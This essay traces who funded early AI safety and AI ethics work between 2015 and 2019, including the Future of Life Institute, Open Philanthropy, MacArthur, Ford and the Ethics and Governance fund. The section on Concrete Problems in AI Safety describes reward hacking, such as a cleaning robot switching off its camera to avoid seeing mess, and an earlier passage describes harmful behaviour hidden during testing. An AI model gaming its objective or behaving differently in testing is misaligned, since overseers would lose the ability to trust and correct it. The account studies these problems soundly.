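The awards also gave less to social questions than the institute had expected. In its call for proposals, it predicted that about 50 per cent would go to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education. If the technical projects on moral judgement, explanation and economic design count as computer science, and all the forecasting counts as policy, then about 57 per cent went to computer science, 27 per cent to policy, 10 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 7 per cent to education.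 The institute had said the split would depend on the applications, so reviewers may have received better ones from computer scientists.

The letter called for robust and beneficial AI in general, and the priorities document included both near-term and long-term examples. The call for proposals then prioritized the long-term problem. The computer science awards were nearly as broad as the letter, with more money for reliable software than for direct control of superhuman machines. The awards on social questions were narrower. The institute's interests were wider than its grants suggest. Later in 2015, it helped launch one open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and another on the inequality that new technology might cause.

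Some grantees also engaged with both sets of concerns. In July 2016, Asaro and Veloso took part in a workshop that New York University held with the White House on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. Asaro spoke there under the title "AI Now", which one of the main AI ethics institutes later used as its name.

### Spending before and after the awards

The best estimates of spending on AI safety come from a guest post that AI Impacts published in February 2017, which gives $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. The figures cover organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the existential risk from superintelligence. They exclude near-term policy, as well as research on verification or transparency by people with other motives.

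The post assumes that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. The institute had paid out the first instalments in 2015, but universities take months to pass money on. On this assumption, the new grants did not contribute to the doubling of spending in 2015, which came mostly from MIRI's growth and the first safety researchers at companies. In 2016 the grantees would have spent about $2.5 million, which was over a third of the field's spending and most of that year's increase.

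These figures are rough. The post values each company researcher at $300,000 a year, a guess that includes computing costs. Several important researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, so the same person's work could count for much more money after the move. The number of organisations with AI safety programmes is probably better evidence of what the grants did. That number rose from essentially two in 2014 to more than 50 in 2016, and many of the new ones were university groups with a grant from the competition.

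### Which grantees stayed in the field

Many of the people who stayed had been in AI safety before 2015. Bostrom ran FHI until Oxford closed it in 2024. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace's $49,310 grant let her project, AI Impacts, employ a part-time researcher for another year. The two training programmes had close ties to the effective altruism movement and continued to attract its donors. In *August 2019* (2019), an effective altruism fund recommended a grant to Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $15,000 for the summer school that Jacob Steinhardt had proposed. All of them might well have carried on without the 2015 grants.

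Russell is a stronger case because he was an established computer scientist, well known outside AI safety. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which continued the work on learning human preferences. Christiano and Long Ouyang both went to OpenAI and worked on training AI with human feedback. Ouyang was first author on the 2022 paper about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI improved by having people rank its answers. His 2015 grant was for programming tools that work out what a user means instead of taking a request literally. The idea is similar, but a $99,750 grant seven years earlier can explain only a little of how InstructGPT came about. Francesca Rossi, who received $275,000 for work on putting ethical principles into machines, became IBM's global leader for AI ethics.

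These careers are easy to trace because the people became well known, so judging by them probably overstates how many of the 37 teams stayed. A guest post on AI Impacts warned that the university grants would run out in 2018 and might leave a "funding cliff". Open Philanthropy filled the gap for some of the grantees' students. In May 2019 it recommended about $2.3 million for eight doctoral students in machine learning, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and one of them was a student of Stefano Ermon, who had won $250,000 in the 2015 competition.

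## Why did Open Philanthropy choose catastrophic risk, and what did it build?

Open Philanthropy chose catastrophic risk mainly because it looked for the causes with the highest stakes. In 2015 it only contributed to the Future of Life Institute's competition. By the end of 2019 it had committed more than $47 million to MIRI, OpenAI, a research centre at Berkeley and doctoral students in machine learning.

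Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, had once doubted that AI risk deserved much attention and guessed that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring it. He changed his mind as he got to know these experts and saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he wrote about the reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He had been in contact with the AI safety community long before he changed his mind. GiveWell's staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011, according to Open Philanthropy's short August 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

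### The argument of May 2016

Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake (importance), how little other people were doing (neglectedness) and how likely money was to help (tractability). Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in two blog posts. He started from the idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is broader than Bostrom's superintelligence, since it would include a system that was good only at scientific research if it sped up technological progress enough.

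In the first post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was moderately confident of that figure and highly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. A survey of leading AI researchers supported this estimate, but he thought many of them had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers who advised Open Philanthropy and whom he described as close friends. With three other researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. None of these problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and the group's combined guesses came to 10 per cent or more.

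The second post, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put misuse and accidents first among the things that could go wrong. In a case of misuse, a government or a terrorist group might use transformative AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. In an accident, a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways nobody had foreseen, and its makers might miss the problem in testing because the harmful behaviour appeared only in the real world. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought it might be likely enough to matter, given the stakes.

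Karnofsky put job loss and inequality in a separate group that he was less likely to work on, for three reasons. These problems would probably develop gradually, giving people time to respond. The damage would be less extreme and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. They were also somewhat less neglected. He called this judgment tentative. He was also interested in surveillance, policing and self-driving cars, but believed that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

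His list of risks does not include discrimination by algorithms. He wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day, which he thought posed few risks and did significant good. A biased model that an employer used to screen résumés therefore fell outside the cause. The size of the stakes he was looking for and his favourable view of existing systems explain the omission better than neglectedness does, since the field that studied such discrimination was also small and new.

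That view also made him wary of regulation. He feared that exaggerated press coverage would lead governments to regulate AI too early, which could slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He was willing to support policy institutes even if they only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

Karnofsky thought the cause was neglected because only a few organisations worked on it, most of them connected to effective altruism and with few links to mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale.

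Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and research on today's methods could be useless by then. He changed his mind because transformative AI, if it arrived within 20 years, might well use methods similar to current ones, and because his advisers had shown him technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. Even if that research produced nothing useful, it would train people who could work on the risks later.

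### How the ranking depends on the stakes

Karnofsky compared causes by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability. He did not publish a full calculation, but a simple one with mostly invented numbers shows how the method works.

Suppose a donor can fund either a project on present harms that is certain to do as much good as saving 500 lives or, for the same money, research on AI catastrophe. Assume that transformative AI has Karnofsky's 10 per cent chance of arriving, that it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and that the research would prevent one such catastrophe in 10,000. The research then has a 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.0001 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or one in five million.

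| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected lives saved, if transformative AI has a 10% chance | Expected lives saved, if it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 2 |
| 7.4 billion (roughly everyone alive in 2016) | 1,480 | 148 |
| 1 trillion (counting future people who would never live) | 200,000 | 20,000 |

With the 10 per cent figure, the research is the better choice if a catastrophe would kill more than 2.5 billion people. With the 1 per cent figure, the threshold rises to 25 billion, more than three times the world's population, so the donor would have to count people not yet born. Two donors who agree on every probability can still rank the causes differently if one expects a disaster that kills 100 million people and the other expects extinction.

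### Objections and replies

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a small probability by enormous stakes. In Pascal's mugging, an extreme case, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because you cannot prove the promise is false. Karnofsky had raised this objection to work on AI risk himself, but in 2016 he replied that his 10 per cent estimate came from a long investigation that could have produced a lower number. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 per cent or less.

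His reply is reasonable about the arrival of transformative AI. But the calculation also depends on the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe and the chance that a grant prevents it. He gave no numbers for either, so the objection still has some force.

Others pointed out that AI researchers had made bad forecasts before. Muehlhauser reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky concluded from his review that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period but fairly cautious since the 1970s. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some forms of advanced AI might be centuries away but had found no systematic argument for that view.

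Karnofsky also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", with his advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing one another's opinions. To check, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI and machine-learning researchers it did not know well, and 25 agreed. Most seemed generally supportive, but most had not thought much about the risks. A few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined, so the check was weakest on the views Open Philanthropy most needed to hear. Open Philanthropy also could not learn from these conversations how a lawyer or a sociologist would have ranked the harms of AI.

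### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 Karnofsky's three advisers, with Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, turned the idea of accident risk into a list of research tasks in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

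| Problem | What the robot might do | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Its objective covers only the cleaning |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Its objective rewards a clean view, not a clean office |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers | It cannot ask people about every object |
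| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket | It tries things out before it knows they are dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | It learned in different surroundings |

One way to limit side effects is to penalize the robot for every change to its surroundings. But if the penalty compares the room now with the room at the start, the robot will also try to stop people from moving the furniture. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, because suddenly letting go would do damage.

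Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simulation in which a program has to move a block past many vases. The vases would stand in different places each time, so the program would have to learn to avoid breaking things in general. They also suggested training a speech recogniser to detect when it is probably wrong, for example with noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents. A doctoral student could begin either project without an opinion about superintelligence.

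Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. They wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without them, and that including them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but wanted to work on systems that people were building or soon would be. He also mentioned that Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. An ethics researcher might have asked who had tested the software and whose photographs were missing from the data. Amodei called the result incredibly offensive and treated it as an example of a machine failing in ways its makers had not intended.

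The paper lists fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems of "both urgency and great promise", but does not set tasks for them. The paper had a large influence on AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its cleaning robot example to explain safety problems.

Open Philanthropy's part in the paper is harder to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks Karnofsky, Dewey and their colleague Nick Beckstead for discussions, but the only grant it names is Christiano's from the 2015 competition. Google employed three of the six researchers who wrote it. Karnofsky described four of the six as friends and advisers in a post with the same title (Karnofsky, 2016), and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund.

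These researchers had helped form Karnofsky's views, so their agreement with him is not evidence that his money changed theirs. The paper could still influence other people, because it showed professors and students what the field's largest new donor wanted.

### Where the money went

The table adds up Open Philanthropy's grants from 2016 to 2019 to its main technical recipients in the United States. The figure for Berkeley includes money for a charity that supplied the centre with staff, but leaves out one small grant of unknown size.

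| Recipient | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.0 | 63% |
| MIRI | 7.1 | 15% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 6.9 | 14% |
| Doctoral fellowships, 2018 and 2019 | 3.6 | 8% |

The basic plan was to build a research field. In a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) explained that a field needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet. He preferred "relationship-based grants", which he made after long conversations with researchers, because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain. Unlike an open competition, this method favours people the programme officer already knows or thinks of approaching.

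Dewey also said that academics at a workshop for grantees had quickly begun to look at their old problems in a way closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. If he was right, the money was changing the content of research, but this was only a grantmaker's impression, and the academics were hoping for grants.

### The Berkeley centre

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. It wanted to help researchers learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and to establish the subject within machine learning. It suggested research topics, mainly on how machines could learn human values, but did not require particular results.

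One reason Open Philanthropy gave for the grant was that new academic centres were very common in successful attempts to build fields. It drew this from its unfinished study of past cases, which Muehlhauser published the next year. Historical precedents therefore influenced at least this grant.

Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, including his grant from the 2015 competition, but had committed most of it. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million, so a government grant might have allowed him to open one later. This account is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy's grant made a difference, although it comes from the funder.

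The ties here were looser than at MIRI or OpenAI. Russell had spoken to GiveWell in 2014 and discussed possible support with Open Philanthropy several times. Open Philanthropy's staff gave only a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

### MIRI

MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's concerns but received far less funding at first. Four advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent research, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand it. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers agreed that MIRI's mathematics was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within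 20 years.

Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year in August 2016, rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly to recognize MIRI's early work on how to give machines the right goals. The grant was still MIRI's largest to date (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy expected to renew it once, but wanted a stronger case for the research within two or three years.

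Open Philanthropy and MIRI had close ties. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI, and Christiano, one of the reviewers, had worked with its staff. Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's agreement with effective altruist values as a point in its favour, but also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

In 2017 a respected machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's new work on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of the advice it received, but largely because of this review it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019.

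These decisions are an example of channelling. At first, Open Philanthropy gave over ten times as much to a university centre close to machine learning as to MIRI, the older institute. A favourable review from one person in machine learning then did much to improve MIRI's prospects. There is less evidence that MIRI changed its research to please the donor. It announced a second research programme, based on machine learning, in May 2016, three months before the first grant, though it was talking to Open Philanthropy by then.

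### OpenAI

OpenAI, a nonprofit research company founded in 2015, asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a much larger grant, and in March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years in general support. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director would oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

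Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. It expected that if transformative AI came soon, OpenAI would probably have much more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. A seat on the board would let Karnofsky argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems. OpenAI already existed before the grant, and its founding donors had pledged $1 billion. Most of its work was on making AI more capable, so general support may also have sped up the technology that worried Open Philanthropy.

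Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant. From August 2017 it generally no longer published such disclosures, and it removed most of the old ones, which makes personal ties behind later grants harder to trace.

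### The doctoral fellowships

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students directly. It chose seven from more than 180 applicants and set aside about $1.2 million to support them for up to five years, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. The second round, in 2019, drew more than 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to form a community.

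The fellows were free to decide which research was most valuable, and their interests were broad. Noam Brown had built a program that beat leading poker professionals, and Ruth Fong studied how to explain the inner workings of neural networks. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning "provably reliable and fair". Her supervisor, Percy Liang, had won a grant in the 2015 competition.

Open Philanthropy influenced the programme mainly by choosing its students. It looked for excellent students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. A fellow like Raghunathan could work on fairness, but a student who cared only about discrimination by existing systems had little reason to apply.

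## Who paid for the early AI ethics institutions, and on what terms?

American foundations, technology companies and a few rich technology investors paid for the early AI ethics institutions. Most of the foundations already supported civil rights or internet policy, and they became interested in algorithms because these had begun to affect that work. AI safety came to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, while AI ethics organisations usually had several funders at once.

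### Foundations with older causes

The Ford Foundation worked on internet policy for years before it made grants on AI. In *Proud to support net neutrality*, the foundation said it had given about $4 million a year over the ten years to 2015 to groups defending net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

In February 2015 Ford joined the MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations in the NetGain Partnership. The partners wanted to know how digital technologies, including algorithms, would help or harm the causes they already supported. Karnofsky had started instead with the technology, asking how much AI might change the world and how badly that could go. A foundation that works on criminal justice will ask how algorithms affect defendants. It can study this in courts that already use them, so it has little reason to think about AI that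 doesn't exist yet.

A year later the partners announced $1.25 million in joint grants, on top of $17 million they had awarded separately, according to Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech* (2016). They called the field "public interest technology" and mainly wanted more people with technical skills to work for governments and charities, a much broader aim than AI ethics.

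### Data & Society

danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft who writes her name in lower case, founded the Data & Society institute in New York in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) calls the gift generous but does not give the sum. boyd also kept her job at Microsoft, so the same company paid for the institute's launch and employed its founder.

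Data & Society soon had funders other than Microsoft. It lists only Microsoft and its research division for 2013, but 13 funders for 2014, including the Ford, Gates, Knight, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the government's National Science Foundation. The list doesn't give amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the budget still came from Microsoft. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017.

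In July 2014 the Ford Foundation approved $50,000 for Data & Society to bring together civil-rights leaders, technologists and researchers to consider how new uses of data affected criminal justice, education, employment, finance, housing and health. Civil-rights groups had fought discrimination in most of these areas for decades.

The MacArthur Foundation gave much more. Its grant list, *Data & Society Research Institute*, includes two large grants for 2014. One was $875,000 for work on privacy and trust that would support "Connected Learning", an approach to education that MacArthur had developed through earlier grants. The other was $400,000 for research on "intelligent systems", meaning software that exercises judgement in place of human managers, in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. The researchers were to look for principles that applied across these fields and draft legal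 recommendations. MacArthur was paying for research on how to govern AI before Musk made his $10 million pledge, though under a different name.

The education grant is the clearest sign that a donor's priorities affected the institute's work, because it served a programme MacArthur already had. But boyd might have chosen a similar subject without the grant. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported that her recent research had been on young people and social media.

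MacArthur's later terms were looser. It gave Data & Society $400,000 in general support in 2016 and another $600,000 in 2018. MacArthur described civil liberties and civil rights as central to the institute's work in its description of the 2016 grant, but said the institute takes no particular position on the issues it studies.

Since January 2020 Data & Society has had a written policy of refusing donors who might appear to influence its research. It adopted the policy more than two years after Microsoft's last grant, so the policy is not evidence of the terms of the founding gift.

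### AI Now

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. Whittaker also led a research group at Google. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools supported the institute, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a partner.

AI Now also took money from the industry it studied. InfluenceWatch, a politically partisan website about advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among AI Now's past funders. The institute became independent in mid-2022 and says it no longer accepts money from companies.

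In October 2017 the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for AI Now to create a position for a civil-rights associate who would guide research on how AI affects people's rights. Funding a position like this is a direct way for a donor to build its framing into an institution, but AI Now had partnered with the ACLU since launching, so Ford was probably strengthening an interest the founders already had. In August 2019 Ford added $250,000 in core support for AI Now's policy research.

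AI Now may have received a larger early grant from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists $1.5 million from Luminate in 2017. It has two entries with that sum and date, but one is probably a duplicate.

### The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund

On 10 January 2017, a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for AI in the public interest. The Omidyar Network, founded by Pierre and Pam Omidyar, and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism and American cities, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. Hoffman had also helped to fund OpenAI, so his giving was not confined to one side of the split between AI ethics and AI safety.

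In their announcement (Omidyar Network, 2017), the donors said they wanted to apply the humanities and social sciences to AI development. They argued that engineers and companies should not shape AI alone, but should work with social scientists, ethicists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers. The Future of Life Institute had defined its aim as producing AI systems that do what people want, while the fund's donors said more about who should take part. A sociologist could therefore qualify for support without showing that her work would prevent any particular disaster.

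The donors' examples were all things algorithms already influenced, such as the news people see, the loans they can get and the jobs they do. The donors suggested five subjects: how to explain AI to the public, how to design it ethically, how to make it fair and accountable, how to let engineers and entrepreneurs keep innovating and making profits, and how to involve more people. None of these was explicitly about catastrophe or machines more capable than people. However, they also asked what "controls" would minimise the harm AI might do to society, and a safety researcher could have argued that this covered her work.

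The fund's structure probably affected the grants as much as its wording did. The donors chose Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and the MIT Media Lab as "anchor institutions". Both had seats on the board that distributed the money. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight principals of the fund, four of whom worked at the anchors. In the same document, Knight told researchers that the fund did not plan an open call for proposals.

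When the fund ended, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) evaluated it for the Miami Foundation, which had administered the money. They found that the fund had awarded $23.3 million in three ways.

| How the fund chose recipients | Awards | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchors | 5 | 14.5 | 62% |
| Through the contacts of the director and the anchors | 29 | 8.1 | 35% |
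| Open competition on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | 0.75 | 3% |

The Future of Life Institute held an open competition, but the Ethics and Governance fund found most of its grantees through existing contacts, much as Dewey did at Open Philanthropy. The fund's first director, Tim Hwang, and the donors wanted to act quickly, with what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset". Harvard and MIT received about two thirds of the money, counting grants to the Berkman Klein Center and other Harvard programmes.

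The range of disciplines was also narrower than the announcement had suggested. Universities received 80 per cent of the money, and many grantees specialised in law, the internet, the media or computing. None of the 39 grantees was a religious organisation, although the donors had invited faith leaders. Most projects brought several disciplines together, but the evaluators could not say whether the fund had strengthened a community, because nobody had defined the community. One grantee called the field "a morass". Many people can easily answer a call based on who should take part, but it gives them less of a common problem to work on.

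### The first $7.6 million

The fund announced its first grants, totalling $7.6 million, on 10 July 2017, the day AI Now held a public symposium at the Media Lab. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists $5.9 million for the two anchors and $1.7 million for seven other organisations. The table shows the purpose of each of those seven grants and the total that Etulain and colleagues report for each recipient over the life of the fund.

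| Recipient | Total received | Purpose of the first grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | $662,000 | Study bias, data collection and health care |
| ITS Rio, Rio de Janeiro | $280,021 | Study AI in Latin America and co-host a symposium on inclusion |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | $252,291 | Bring lawyers and engineers together on how to interpret AI systems |
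| Access Now, Brussels | $200,000 | Help put new European data-protection rights into practice |
| Data & Society, New York | $200,000 | Study the human labour inside AI systems |
| FAT ML, international | $166,714 | Hold a research conference |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | $100,000 | Study the ethical use of AI in Asia |

These totals add up to $1.86 million, slightly more than the amount the fund announced in July 2017, so at least one of the seven probably received more money later. The Berkman Klein Center had helped set up the Digital Asia Hub, and it organised the Rio symposium with ITS Rio on behalf of a worldwide network of internet research centres. In these cases the fund was bringing an existing network of internet scholars into AI.

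Data & Society's project is a good example of what social scientists could add. Its researchers used ethnography, watching people at work and talking to them, to find the human labour that descriptions of AI leave out. One system they studied was Sepsis Watch, an iPad app that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An engineer might test how often the estimate is right, while an ethnographer would also ask who reads it, whether that person can persuade a doctor to act on it, and who is blamed if it is wrong.

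The anchors began with the media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles, all of which had been in the news while the donors were planning the fund in 2016. Misinformation had spread on social media before the Brexit vote and the American presidential election. The news organisation ProPublica had reported racial bias in software that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A Tesla driver had died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot. Another donor starting in the same year might well have chosen similar subjects, which weakens the case that this fund's framing set the agenda.

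Some of the work also began before the funding. By the time the fund started, the Media Lab's Moral Machine website had already collected 2.5 million answers to questions about whom a self-driving car should save if it must hit somebody. The grants helped the lab continue this research, but the lab had chosen the question itself.

### From a workshop to a conference

The FAT ML workshop had met since 2014 without a large grant, always alongside a bigger machine-learning conference. The fund then gave $166,714 to Cornell University, where the workshop's co-founder Solon Barocas taught. The organisers told the evaluators that this money allowed them to hold a conference of their own.

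The first FAT* conference, now called ACM FAccT, took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release, the organizers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and said they expected more than 450 people. The funders were the Ethics and Governance fund, MacArthur, Google, Facebook's research division and the software company H2O.ai.

One of the two best-paper awards went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson for a study of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people. If the bank must approve the same number from each group, it might approve 50 from each. It would then turn down ten people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to ten in the second who would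 not. That is 20 mistakes among 200 applicants, so accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent. The other award went to a study of software that helped officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

Another paper came from the fund's anchor institutions. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, including the Media Lab's director Joi Ito and the Berkman Klein Center's co-founder Jonathan Zittrain, argued that courts should use data to find out what would help defendants, not only to predict who will offend. The fund had therefore supported both the conference and some of the research its organisers selected. This is not evidence that the funder controlled the conference, because this was one of 17 papers and 46 researchers helped choose the programme.

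The conference opened within eight months of the grant's announcement, so the timing is consistent with the grant having had an influence. There is much less evidence that the donors changed the content of the research. The organisers had chosen the words "fairness, accountability and transparency" in 2014, and the fund repeated them in its description of the grant. Lawyers and social scientists had already attended the first workshop. The money seems to have helped an existing group grow without changing what it studied.

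It is hard to know what would have happened without the grant. Google, Facebook and MacArthur all paid for the conference, and similar workshops on recommender systems and language software were already running. Another donor might have supplied the missing money, perhaps a year later. If Google or Facebook had supplied all of it, the conference would have depended on companies whose products its researchers examined.

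The conference soon found longer-term support from Luminate, which announced $500,000 over three years in *Advancing our understanding of the impacts of algorithmic systems*. This was three times what the fund had given. More than 500 people came to the 2019 meeting in Atlanta, the first after Luminate's grant. That year the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, and it still meets every year. Barocas told the evaluators that he knew countless stories of people who met there and wrote a paper together for the next year, often across disciplines. The organisers also believed that the conference had made fairness a legitimate subject in technical fields that used to ignore it. They are not neutral judges, but the steady growth in attendance and submissions supports their view.

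### Money for both agendas

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence worked on AI ethics and AI safety together. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million in December 2015 to establish the centre and fund it for ten years. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped write the proposal (CSER, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015). The philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led the new centre from Cambridge. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley.

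The Ethics and Governance fund included the centre in its first round, although people from AI safety had helped to design it. The fund paid for work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its results. The European Union's new data-protection law was due to take effect in May 2018, and lawyers wanted to know what explanations it would entitle people to. Safety researchers need the same methods to find out whether a system is pursuing the goal its makers intended.

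Some researchers received money from both AI safety and AI ethics funders. Adrian Weller won a grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition for research on controlling very capable machines. The evaluators of the Ethics and Governance fund list two papers he wrote with Ghahramani and others, one on interpretability and one on fairness. The fund also gave $250,000, partly for research on AI experts' opinions and forecasts, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. These two grants from the fund came to only 2 per cent of its awards, but they show that its donors did not exclude organisations with roots in AI safety.

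Observers also sometimes grouped the two fields together. In January 2017, *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* listed the new fund alongside the Future of Life Institute, Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Leverhulme Centre as examples of donors' efforts to make AI beneficial. The list also included a $10 million endowment for the ethics of computing that the law firm K&L Gates had given Carnegie Mellon University.

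### The main grants compared

The table sets the main ethics grants beside the safety grants. The sums are what donors committed, in millions of dollars.

| Date | Donor | Sum | Recipient | Stated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | MacArthur | 2.4 | Data & Society | Social effects of data-driven technology |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | 10.0 | Future of Life Institute | Keeping AI robust and beneficial |
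| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | 1.2 | Future of Life Institute | Keeping AI robust and beneficial |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | 15.0 | Leverhulme Centre | Long-term opportunities and challenges of AI |
| 2016–2019 | Open Philanthropy | 6.9 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | How machines can learn human values |
| 2016–2019 | Open Philanthropy | 7.1 | MIRI | Risks from advanced AI |
| Late 2016 | K&L Gates | 10.0 | Carnegie Mellon University | Ethics of computing |
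| January 2017 | Omidyar Network, Hoffman, Knight and others | 27.0 | Ethics and Governance fund | AI in the public interest |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | 30.0 | OpenAI | Risks from advanced AI |
| 2017 and 2019 | Ford | 0.5 | AI Now | Effects of AI on rights |
| 2018 and 2019 | Open Philanthropy | 3.6 | Doctoral students | Long-term effects of AI |
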